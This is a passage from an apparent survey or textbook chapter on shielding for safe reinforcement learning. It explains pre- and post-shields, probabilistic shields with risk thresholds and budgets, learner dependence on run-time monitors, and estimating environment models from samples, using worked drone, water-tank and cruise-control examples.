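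In Q-learning, the update must also take its maximum over only the safe next actions, as Krasowski and colleagues explain. Otherwise, an unsafe action that the learner has never tried could keep a high starting value and inflate the estimates for the states that lead to it.

### Post-shields and the reward for a replaced action

A *post-shield* acts after the learner has chosen:

1. The learner picks any action.
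2. If the action stays in the winning region, the shield passes it on. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with a safe one.
3. The machine executes the action it receives.
4. The learner receives the reward and the next observation.

Shielding works with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that cannot be retrained. The learner can also submit several ranked actions. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one, and substitutes its own action only if all of them are unsafe.

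Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the learner asks to open the valve, but the shield replaces that action and keeps the valve closed. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest two options for what the learner should record for the action that the machine did not execute.

One option is to record a punishment for "open" and the real reward for "closed". The learner can then find out that opening at 95 litres is bad without flooding the floor. But it isn't guaranteed to learn this in every state, because it may have visited some states too rarely, and a neural network may generalise wrongly from those it did visit. Unsafe actions can therefore remain in the final policy, so the shield has to stay on after training.

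The other option is to record the real reward for both actions. "Open" then has the same value as "closed" at 95 litres, because selecting either leads to the same result. Training therefore doesn't discourage the learner from selecting "open", and an optimal policy may select it every time. This is harmless while the shield is in place, but without the shield, selecting "open" would cause an overflow.

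A pre-shield also has to stay on, because a learner that has never tried the blocked actions has no experience of their consequences and may take them if they become available.

### What the proofs establish

The restriction is correct because, as argued earlier, a controller that always chooses a listed action never leaves the winning region. This is true however the controller chooses among the listed actions, so a learner is safe from the first training step, whether it uses a table, a neural network or random choice. As with any synthesised controller, the guarantee holds only if the abstraction covers the real environment and the observations are correct.

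Alshiekh and colleagues also prove *minimal interference*, meaning that a shield blocks an action only when it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the environment can force a violation after that action using only behaviour that the abstraction allows. An MDP in which everything the abstraction allows has a positive probability fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. If the learner took the blocked action in that MDP, a violation would have a positive probability, whatever the learner did afterwards. Any shield that is safe in every environment that fits the abstraction must therefore block the action too.

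The theorem guarantees minimal interference only relative to the abstraction, so a shield can still be overcautious. With five-litre bands, the coarse tank model gives a shield that blocks opening the valve at 85 litres, although the true limit is 93. The shield is still minimally interfering because the action cannot be proved safe in the coarse model.

The third result is that a learning algorithm that converges on every MDP still converges when shielded, because the shield and the environment together form an MDP whose states also include the shield's state. The algorithm finds the best policy the shield allows, which may yield less reward than the best policy overall.

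This argument requires the shield to replace actions in the same way every time, or at random with fixed probabilities, because otherwise the combined process would change during learning. The learner must also observe the shield's state, unless the latest observation already determines it. In the tank, for example, whether the valve can switch at 50 litres depends on how long it has kept its current setting. A learner that sees only the water level would find that the same request sometimes works and sometimes does not.

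### Cruise control with an adversary in front

Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* applies the combination in UPPAAL Stratego to a car called Ego, which follows another called Front. Once a second, Ego chooses its acceleration without knowing what Front will do. Front then chooses its own, which may be the worst possible reply. The model updates the distance by the rule

new distance = old distance + (old relative speed + new relative speed) / 2

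where the relative speed is Front's speed minus Ego's.

Suppose the cars are 20 apart at equal speeds, the distance must stay above 5, and each car can change its speed by 2 per second. If Ego keeps accelerating while Front keeps braking, the relative speed goes from 0 to −4, −8 and −12 over three seconds, and the distance falls to 18, 12 and 2. At 12 it is already too late to prevent a violation, because even if Ego brakes as hard as Front in the third second, the relative speed stays at −8 and the distance falls to 4. The game solver therefore has to exclude some states where the distance is still well above 5. The smallest safe distance grows roughly with the square of the speed at which the cars approach each other.

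The synthesised strategy provably prevents such violations. Random driving caused one within 100 seconds in about 85 per cent of simulated runs. The proof covers only whole-number distances at whole seconds, and the cars can be slightly closer in between. At each whole second the distance is above 5, so it is at least 6. If the relative speed changes steadily by c during a second, the distance falls at most c/8 below the smaller of its values at the start and end of that second. With the accelerations in the example above, c is at most 4, so the distance never falls below 5.5.

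The learner was trained to choose safe actions that minimised the distance summed over 100 seconds. This cut the mean distance from 138 with random safe actions to 24. The driving also became much smoother, with relative speeds ranging from −4 to 4 instead of −22 to 30.

Both figures come with the same safety guarantee, so the drop in distance measures how poor random choice is, not how much worst-case safety worsens the result. Measuring that effect would require comparing 24 with the result of a learner that is free to take unsafe actions. UPPAAL made this comparison for the trip to Sydney, but the cruise-control example does not include it.

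### Does a shield speed up learning?

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks:

| Task | Safety requirement | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9-by-9 grid | Hit no walls, and stay on a bomb for at most two steps in a row | 2 seconds | Faster |
| Robot on a 15-by-9 grid | Hit neither walls nor a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Better route in one version |
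| Car driving round a block | Hit no walls | 2 seconds | Faster |
| Submarine in the video game *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | Not reported | None |
| Water tank | Keep the level and valve limits | Under 1 second | Faster |

The shielded learners never violated the requirements, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the experiment. On the 9-by-9 grid, an unshielded learner with a large penalty for unsafe actions ended with a lower reward than a shielded one. The penalty discouraged violations but also made the task harder to learn.

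The car steered towards one of eight headings, based on its position and direction in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. Its shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors to measure these.

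Shields can speed up learning because the learner doesn't have to find out by trial and error which actions are unsafe, and because a post-shield can let it make several updates from a single step. If the learner ranks three actions and all three are unsafe, it can update its estimates for these and for the action that the shield executed. On the 15-by-9 grid, only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty found the shortest route. The versions with a penalty or a single action settled on longer ones.

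*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result in a two-drone demonstration. One drone delivers packages, and the shield is built on the assumption that the other is trying to hit it. Over five runs, the learner with a pre-shield had no collisions and reached its final performance much sooner than the unshielded learner. The unshielded learner eventually learned to avoid the other drone and earned a similar reward, but it had many collisions while learning.

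Shields can also slow learning. The same survey notes that a shield that often overrides the learner gives it less varied experience. Unsafe states can be informative too, since a learner that has experienced a few crashes may learn the machine's behaviour better.

Published comparisons may also make safe methods look better than they are. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate earlier work with its original code and found that some studies gave only the safe learners easier starting positions, or tuned the settings only for them. Others made the unsafe learners practise recovering from crashes that no real machine would survive. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. The safety proof is therefore a stronger reason to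 use shields than faster learning.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Machines with continuous actions, such as the thrust of a rotor, have infinitely many safe actions, so a shield cannot list them. Krasowski and colleagues compare three ways to keep the learner's action in the safe set:

- *Masking* lets the learner choose only safe actions, as a pre-shield does. For continuous actions, their version rescales the whole range. If the actions run from −10 to 10 and the safe ones from −2 to 2, it multiplies the learner's choice by 0.2.
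- *Replacement* substitutes either a random safe action or the output of a backup controller for an unsafe action.
- *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the one the learner chose. The section on continuous motion describes barrier functions, a common way to compute it.

They tested the methods on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. All three methods used the same set of safe states. The learning algorithms included PPO, with continuous actions or a fixed list of them, and TD3, a method for continuous actions. The table gives the mean reward over 30 test episodes after training, where values closer to zero are better:

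| Method | PPO, continuous | PPO, fixed list | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Random replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Random replacement with penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Projection with penalty | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.22 |

No shielded policy violated the safety limits. Without a shield, the violation rate was 94 per cent for continuous PPO and 95 per cent for TD3, but zero for PPO with a fixed list of actions, which also matched the best shielded reward. A shield can therefore prevent frequent violations or make no visible difference to the finished policy. On the simpler task of balancing a pendulum, the final policies differed little with or without a shield.

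Replacement did best during training when averaged over the five algorithm variants tested. The table shows that the ranking depends on the algorithm, since masking was the best method for TD3 and the worst for continuous PPO. Many of the differences are also smaller than the variation between test episodes. The results therefore support replacement as a sensible first choice, but they don't show that it is best in general.

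Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. That action lies on the edge of the safe set, so it often takes the machine to a state with few safe actions left. After several such corrections in a row, there may be hardly any. Small rounding errors can also prevent the program from finding a safe action, in which case it needs a backup controller. In the test episodes, projection changed 47 per cent of the actions of continuous PPO, compared with 23 per cent for random replacement.

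Replacement with a backup controller is also the simplest method to compute, because it needs only one safe action per state, whereas masking with a fixed list requires checking every action on the list.

Krasowski and colleagues also compared what the learner records after a correction. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises linking the reward to the action that the shield executed. In the comparison, this worked for TD3, which can learn from actions that its own policy did not choose. It worked badly for PPO, which is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. With continuous actions and random replacement, PPO's reward fell to −0.43, and the shield was still changing 86 per cent of its actions after training.

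Recording the learner's own action with a penalty for each correction gave the best results on average. On the 15-by-9 grid, however, penalties led to longer routes. A penalty probably helps when corrections disturb the task, as they do for a hovering drone, and hurts when the best route runs close to unsafe actions. A designer should try training with and without the penalty.

### Learners that depend on the shield

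A learner that never experiences the consequences of its mistakes may not learn to avoid them. To see whether learners come to depend on a safety monitor in this way, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and tested them with and without the monitor. This kind of monitor is called *run time assurance* in aerospace, and it works like a post-shield. In the version described here, the monitor simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over after the learner's next action. If the backup could no longer keep the machine safe, the monitor rejects the action and the backup takes over at once.

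In one task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres a second. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the two get closer, from about 0.4 metres a second at 100 metres. The figures below are average success rates for PPO over ten random seeds. In runs with a penalty, the agent lost a little reward each time the monitor intervened.

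| Training | Success with the monitor on | Success with the monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, penalty | 89% | 92% |

The agents in the first row had clearly come to depend on the monitor. The penalty reduced this dependence in two dimensions, and in three dimensions the penalised agents did as well without the monitor as with it. On a pendulum task, every agent succeeded with or without it. Dependence also varied with the random seed, so one successful test without a shield is weak evidence that the next training run will produce an agent that can do without one.

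Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. Most of the agents that performed best without a monitor had trained without one and received penalties for real violations. Training this way may be better in a simulator, where violations do no damage. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend using a monitor and penalizing the agent for each intervention.

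*Learning When to Act* (2026) found a similar benefit from a shield on three control tasks. The learner also decides how long to wait before the next control update, and longer waits save communication. With the shield and its penalty disabled, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a drone. The cart and the drone also strayed further from their targets. But this comparison removes the shield and the penalty together, so it does not separate their effects.

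The safety proof already requires the shield to stay on, so a learner's dependence on the shield does not break the proof. This dependence matters when the shield fails. For example, if a pipe bursts in the water tank, the game enters its "paradise" state, in which the shield allows every action. A learner that has always relied on the shield then has to handle an emergency without having learned to avoid one. Designers can check for dependence in advance by counting how often the shield intervenes in the finished system and by testing the policy without the shield in a simulator.

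### Several learners at once

A single shield can protect several machines if it observes all of them and controls all their actions. The game grows very quickly as machines are added, since three drones with four directions each have 64 combinations of actions in every state. Every machine also depends on this central shield.

Separate shields avoid this, but each relies on assumptions about the other machines. If each drone's shield treats the other drones as opponents, the shields may keep them all out of a corridor they could easily share by flying on the right. If the shields assume cooperation, their guarantees hold only as long as the drones cooperate. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that most verification problems are undecidable for distributed systems, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Researchers have still built central and separate shields for particular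 problems.

Separate shields can work if each machine guarantees something the others can rely on, such as staying on its own side of the corridor, and its shield enforces that guarantee. This keeps the individual games small, but the designer has to find guarantees that are strong enough to help the other machines and weak enough for each shield to enforce.

### Liveness and the value of a deadline

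A list of safe actions cannot stop a learner from postponing a liveness goal forever. Such a goal usually has no maximally permissive strategy, so any permissive strategy excludes some good ones. Wen and colleagues measured this loss on a 3-by-3 grid where a robot had to keep returning to either of two corners.

They first restricted the learner to the actions allowed by a permissive strategy for this liveness property. They then replaced the property with a deadline, using a counter that restarts at each visit and must stay below a fixed limit. The deadline is a safety property, so it has a maximally permissive strategy.

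| Requirement | Highest learned reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a corner again and again | 5.74 | 10 seconds |
| Counter below 4 | 8.09 | 10 seconds |
| Counter below 8 | 9.24 | 27 seconds |
| Counter below 20 | 9.86 | 276 seconds |

Even the tightest deadline gave a much higher reward than the liveness property, although a deadline is the stricter requirement. The permissive strategy for the liveness property excluded too many good choices. Longer deadlines bring the reward closer to the limit of 10, but each extra counter value adds states to the game, so learning takes longer.

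A shield can also help a learner satisfy a liveness property by keeping it out of states from which success is impossible. For example, it can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that this can be enough to satisfy the property if the learner keeps exploring at random, because it will eventually try every action the shield allows. That assumption is more realistic during training than in deployment, where designers usually switch exploration off.

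Without a deadline, the shield has to force progress at some point, but no moment is obviously right. An intervention may be unnecessary, since a drone might have flown to its destination on its own a minute later. Some methods penalize both interference and delay, and choose the moment that balances the two. A deadline is a clearer criterion whenever the designer can name an acceptable one.

### What current tools automate

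Until recently, using a shield meant writing a formal model, running a separate synthesis program and connecting its output to the learner by hand. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that automates most of this. It works with Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning programs and simulated environments. For the grid worlds that come with it, the user needs three steps:

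1. One command translates the grid world into a formal model.
2. Another computes the risk of every action in every state, once, before training starts.
3. A wrapper around the environment gives the learner the list of permitted actions at each step.

The user sets the highest risk that the shield may allow. A limit of zero gives an absolute shield, and the next section covers higher limits. If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield allows only the least risky ones. The library also offers post-shields, which replace unsafe actions in a way the user chooses, such as by braking.

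In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The adversary was modelled as an opponent, and the permitted risk was zero. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively, and the number of times it was caught kept rising. In the two-drone demonstration, however, the unshielded learner eventually performed as well as the shielded one, so how much a shield helps depends on how hard the danger is to learn to avoid.

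Modelling is still the hard part. Outside these grid worlds, the user has to write the formal model and a function that translates each observation into a state of that model. If the function assigns a drone to the wrong cell, the shield allows actions that are safe in that cell but may be unsafe where the drone actually is. TempestPy also stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add compressed representations and generate models automatically for robotics simulators.

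## Allowing a stated risk instead of none

An absolute shield works only if the controller always has an action that is safe whatever the environment does. Often there is no such action, for example because sensors and brakes occasionally fail. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model in which a sensor never fails is too optimistic, while a game in which it can fail at every step is too pessimistic to give a useful controller. The alternative is to restore the probabilities, which makes the model an MDP again, and to limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out.

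### The smallest possible risk

A shield of this kind needs to know how dangerous each action is if the controller does everything it can to stay safe afterwards. Let x(s, h) be the smallest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already bad. If s is not bad and h is 0, it is 0. In all other cases,

x(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1)

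x(s, h) = the smallest x(s, a, h) over all actions a

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to, with one step fewer to go. The risk of a state is that of its safest action. A program computes the values for h = 1, then h = 2 and so on, in time proportional to the horizon h.

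The delivery drone gives a two-step example. There are buildings in cells 5A and 5B, and a gust pushes the drone north-east with probability 0.05. Suppose there are no other buildings nearby. With one step to go:

- In 4A, a gust always pushes the drone into 5B, and "north" carries no other risk, so x(4A, 1) = 0.05.
- In 3B and 4B, "north" can end only in free cells, so both have a risk of 0.

Now suppose the drone is in 3A with two steps to go. "East" leads to 4A with probability 0.95 and to 4B with probability 0.05, so its risk is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.0475. "North" leads to 3B or 4B and has a risk of 0, so the risk of 3A is also 0.

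With a horizon of one step, "east" would have looked just as safe as "north", because both cells it can lead to are free and the danger appears only in the second step.

### A limit on each action

The usual probabilistic shield allows an action if x(s, a, h) is at most a threshold ε. In 3A, with a two-step horizon, the shield allows "east" at ε = 0.05 and blocks it at ε = 0.03.

In 4A, no action meets a threshold of 0.03, so the shield needs a fallback, such as TempestPy's rule of allowing only the least risky actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser fallback that allows every action whose risk is within a small margin κ of the safest one.

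The first probabilistic shield avoided the problem by using a relative threshold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) argued that a fixed limit makes little sense in a state where every action is risky. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the risk of the safest action, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always meets this condition, so the shield always allows at least one action. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any risk, even one in a billion.

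Neither kind of shield accounts for risks the learner has already taken. The survey illustrates this with a requirement that the probability of failure within four steps be at most 0.1. Suppose action A is safe and action B fails with probability 0.1. The shield allows B at every step, because the learner could choose A from then on and keep the remaining risk at 0.1. A learner that chooses B all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If the threshold and B's failure probability are both 0.05, a learner that chooses B 20 times fails with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

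The survey accepts this weakness on the grounds that a shield that kept count would block actions because of risks the learner had already come through unharmed. This reasoning has some merit, since a drone that has survived three gusts is in no more danger than one that has met none. Brorholt and colleagues give the more practical reason that a shield without memory is easier to compute.

Still, the threshold limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole mission. To keep the total risk of 20 equally risky decisions within 5 per cent, a designer would have to limit each one to about 0.26 per cent. That limit would also prevent a learner from taking a single 5 per cent risk and none afterwards, although doing so would meet the requirement.

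### Flying between buildings in the wind

The survey's wind experiment, in which the unrestricted learner flew the narrow path between the buildings, also shows how permitting a small risk can help. The wind again had a 5 per cent probability of displacing the drone. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the learner still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them than it did without a shield. With a threshold of 0, it flew around them instead, which lowered its final reward.

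The two learners that could take some risk learned faster and earned more than both the learner with no shield and the one with a threshold of 0. The learner with a threshold of 0 earned less because it had to take the detour to be certain of safety, and more training would not change that. The unshielded learner could have flown any route the shielded ones flew, so its lower reward means that it had not found the best route by the end of training.

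The thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 led to similar routes, so on this grid whether the learner could take any risk mattered more than how much. A different arrangement of buildings could easily give a different result.

### Why no shield can do everything

A shield with memory could track past risks and bound the risk of the whole run. Ideally, it would also leave unchanged any policy that already meets the bound. Absolute shields achieve the equivalent of both, but probabilistic shields cannot always do so. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for every bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield can both guarantee the bound and leave every safe policy unchanged.

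Their example uses a bound of 0.5. A random first step leads to state L or state R, each with probability 0.5. In both states, the controller can choose a safe action or a fatal one, which always leads to failure. Three policies matter:

| Policy | In L | In R | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal in L only | Fatal | Safe | 0.5 |
| Fatal in R only | Safe | Fatal | 0.5 |
| Mixture | Fatal | Fatal | 1 |

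The first two policies meet the bound, so the shield should leave them unchanged. When a run reaches L and the controller selects the fatal action, the shield cannot distinguish the policy that is fatal only in L from the mixture, because the two have behaved identically so far. Blocking the action would interfere with a safe policy, so the shield has to allow it. For the same reason, it has to allow the fatal action in R. It therefore leaves the mixture unchanged too, and the mixture fails in every run.

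Giving the shield more memory would not help, because it observes only one run, while the probability of failure depends on everything the policy might do, including in branches that the run never enters. This problem does not arise with a bound of 0, because the fatal action is unacceptable in L whatever the policy would have done in R.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

No shield can have both properties, so a designer has to give up part of one. Heck and colleagues define shields that use different assumptions about the branches hidden from them.

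An *optimistic shield* assumes that the policy would have taken the safest actions everywhere else. At each step of the run, it calculates

(probability of reaching this point) × (risk of the choice − risk of the safest action)

where "risk" is the smallest probability of ever reaching a bad state. It adds these amounts up and allows the choice if the total is at most the bound minus the unavoidable risk at the start. In the example, the fatal action in L adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is exactly within the bound. The same is true in R, so the optimistic shield lets the mixture through. It never alters a safe policy, but it intervenes only once no safe policy could have made the choices it has observed.

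A *pessimistic shield* assumes that the policy would have taken the most dangerous actions everywhere else. It allows a risky choice only after the policy has behaved safely enough in the current run to offset this assumed risk. In the example, it blocks the fatal action in both states. It guarantees the bound but blocks many safe policies.

A *saturated shield* guarantees the bound, and allowing any further policy would break it. In the example, it can allow the fatal action in L and block it in R, or the reverse. It can also let a policy choose the fatal action with probability up to p in L and 1 − p in R, since the total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many, and each blocks some safe policies that another allows.

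Heck and colleagues know of no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield, so they approach one gradually. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's past choices and the history before each one. It adds a choice to the shield if even the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the bound. The resulting shield therefore depends on the order of the log. If the fatal action in L comes first, the program permits it and later rejects the one in R.

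The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, starting with no log. It must then wait until an episode ends before it permits anything new. If it updated the shield during an episode, it would permit the fatal action in whichever of the two states the first run reached, so the mixture would certainly fail in its first episode.

Heck and colleagues measured the risk and the share of choices that each shield allowed. The table shows their results for two drone-delivery problems, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states, a bound of 0.2 and an agent that ignored safety:

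| Shield | Small problem: risk | Small problem: choices allowed | Large problem: risk | Large problem: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Built while running | 0.160 | 54% | 0.197 | 73% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% | 0.200 | 74% |
| Threshold on added risk | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 92% |
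| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 97% |

The pessimistic shield allowed no more choices than the one restricted to the safest actions, so its extra calculations had no benefit here. The optimistic shield exceeded the bound on both problems. The two gradually built shields stayed just within the bound and allowed far more choices than the other safe shields. When the bound was 0.05, however, the shield built from a log allowed only 26 per cent of choices on each problem.

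The threshold shield in the table has no memory and limits how far a choice's risk can exceed that of the safest action. On the large problem, it happened to meet the bound and allowed more choices than any shield with a guarantee. On the small problem, it never intervened, and the agent exceeded the bound. A threshold shield can therefore meet the bound but doesn't guarantee it, so a designer has to measure the resulting risk separately for each agent.

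The gradually built shields work best for an agent that repeats itself. For an agent that acted at random on the small problem, the shield built from a log of a million steps allowed 72 per cent of choices, the same as the shield that allowed only the safest actions. This is probably because random behaviour rarely produces the same history twice. A version that ignored history allowed 81 per cent and still met the same bound of 0.2.

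### Budgets that the learner divides in advance

The impossibility proof relies on the shield knowing nothing about a policy except the choices it has observed. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change this by making the learner declare its plans. The learner starts with a *violation budget* equal to the permitted probability of failure. Whenever it chooses an action, it also has to state how much budget it will have in each state that could come next. The shield accepts the declaration if it meets two conditions:

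- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most the current budget.
- No next budget is smaller than the unavoidable risk in that state.

These conditions guarantee the bound. The unavoidable risk in a bad state is 1, so by the second condition, a run has a budget of 1 when it fails. By the first condition, the average budget over all runs never rises above its starting value. If a learner started with a budget of 0.05 and more than 5 per cent of its runs failed, those runs alone would push the average above 0.05. Its probability of failing is therefore at most 0.05, however long the runs are.

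Action B fails with probability 0.1, so a learner with a budget of 0.1 can choose it once. A run that fails needs a budget of 1, which uses up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves nothing for the runs that survive. With a starting budget of 0.2, a run that survives B has (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.11, left, which is enough to choose B once more. After that, about 0.01 is left, and the shield blocks B. The total probability of failure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

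The program must never underestimate the unavoidable risk, or the learner could enter a state with too small a budget to leave it safely. The usual repeated calculation approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use *interval iteration*, which also computes an upper bound, and build the shield from that bound.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to unknown probabilities and state that their shield admits every safe policy. This seems to contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, but the example with L and R shows that it does not. The learner starts with a budget of 0.5 and can divide it in several ways:

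| Declared budget in L | Declared budget in R | Average | Shield's response | What the learner may then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Accepts | Choose the fatal action in L only |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Accepts | Choose the fatal action in R only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accepts | Choose it half the time in either state |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Rejects | – |

The shield accepts each of the two safe policies with its own declaration. The mixture would need a budget of 1 in both L and R, and the shield rejects this before the run reaches either state. When a run arrives in L, the shield already has the learner's declaration for R, which the shields in the theorem never receive.

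"Admits" therefore means different things in the two works. For Heck and colleagues, a shield admits a policy if the policy can run unchanged without declaring anything. For Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, a shield admits a policy if some acceptable declaration exists for it. If a designer fixed the declaration in advance, for example at 1 for L and 0 for R, the result would be an ordinary shield, which would block the policy that is fatal only in R, as the theorem implies. The claim to admit every safe policy is also exact only if the program has exact values for the unavoidable risks. Otherwise, the learner may lose a little reward, up to a limit that the researchers calculate.

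This freedom makes learning harder, because the learner has to find good declarations as well as good actions. It also prevents users from simply placing the shield in front of a finished policy that makes no declarations. In the 2025 experiments, the shielded learner stayed within its bound throughout training on every task and clearly outperformed constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian version of PPO. It usually learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO, and much more slowly on two tasks where the direct route led through lava and the learner had to find a way round.

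A limit on average cost across runs can also permit policies that the same limit on each run would rule out. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the average cost must be at most 0.5 and the best policy chooses each of two actions half the time. A method that applies the limit to every run, like the one in PPOSauté, cannot find this policy, because one of the actions leads to a run that costs more than 0.5. ProSh needs no model and learns to estimate the unavoidable cost, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

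The same averaging can also allow certain failure in some runs. A controller that reaches L with a budget of 1 may choose an action that is certain to fail and still meet the bound, because half of all runs never reach L. A threshold of 0.5 on each action would have blocked the fatal action in both states, but it would not stop smaller risks from adding up. Where both problems matter, a designer can impose a budget for the whole run and a threshold for each action.

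### Choosing the number and the horizon

The permitted risk is an input to the mathematics, so a person has to choose it. Jansen and colleagues give the example of limiting a self-driving taxi's probability of a collision to 0.5 per cent. In their 2025 experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used bounds from 0.1 per cent for a data-streaming task to 5 per cent for a grid with bombs. These figures are settings for research problems, not judgements about how much harm people should accept.

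Such a figure means little unless we know whether it applies to a trip or a year. For a taxi that makes 20 trips a day, a 0.5 per cent risk per trip may mean a collision about once every ten days, while the same risk per year means an average of one in 200 years. Engineers can calculate how much each limit reduces performance, as they did for three thresholds in the wind experiment. How much risk is acceptable also depends on how bad the harm is and who suffers it, and the engineers are often not the people at risk.

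The horizon matters as much as the threshold. If every action carries a risk of failure of at least r, where r is greater than zero, the probability of completing n steps without failure is at most (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For the car's controller described at the start, which runs a one-in-a-million risk ten times a second, the probability of failure reaches 97 per cent in a hundred hours. Over an infinite horizon, failure is certain, so no controller can keep its probability below 1.

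An infinite horizon still works if the controller can end the risk, for example by landing the drone and leaving it on the ground. The budget shields set no time limit, and neither do those of Heck and colleagues, whose test problems all had some policy that could avoid failure altogether. If risk is unavoidable for as long as the machine runs, the designer needs a finite horizon. The survey suggests using the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

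A shield with too short a horizon misses dangers. With a threshold of 0.03 and a one-step horizon, for example, the shield allows the drone to fly east from 3A. If the drone arrives in 4A, every action has a risk of at least 0.05, and the shield can only allow the least risky one. The horizon therefore has to be long enough for the controller to escape any danger that its next action could cause.

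The survey also suggests changing the threshold during training, tightening it when the learner approaches dangerous states and relaxing it as the learner becomes more skilled. This can help exploration, but it also changes how much harm is permitted, so a designer should set a fixed upper limit.

None of these limits protects against wrong probabilities. If gusts pushed the drone off course 10 per cent of the time instead of 5, flying east from 3A would have a two-step risk of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A shield built with the 5 per cent figure and a threshold of 0.05 would still allow the move.

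## Learning the environment model and keeping a guarantee

Every shield so far required someone to supply a model of the environment, whereas reinforcement learning is attractive because it doesn't need one. One could object that shields therefore work only where learning is least useful, since a designer who knows how the environment behaves could compute a good controller without a learner.

This objection overestimates what a shield has to know. The water tank's shield needs limits on inflow and outflow but no information about the heater, whose energy use the learner can discover for itself. An absolute shield needs to know only which outcomes are possible. A probabilistic shield does need numbers, but a program can estimate them from data:

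1. Run the system and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
2. For each transition, compute an interval that contains the true probability with a stated confidence.
3. Treat the result as a *robust MDP*, in which an opponent may choose any probabilities inside the intervals.
4. Compute a shield that is safe against the opponent's worst choice.
5. Collect more data with the shield in place, and repeat.

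### How many samples a probability takes

Suppose a drone makes n moves and a gust displaces it in a share p̂ of them. If the moves are independent and the true probability p stays the same, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by η or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ η) ≤ 2e^(−2nη²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the permitted chance of a miss, and solving for n gives

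n = ln(2/δ) / (2η²)

Estimating the probability to within 0.01 at 99 per cent confidence means setting η and δ to 0.01, so n is 5.298 / 0.0002, or about 26,500 moves. Estimating it to within 0.001 at the same confidence takes a hundred times as many moves, about 2.6 million.

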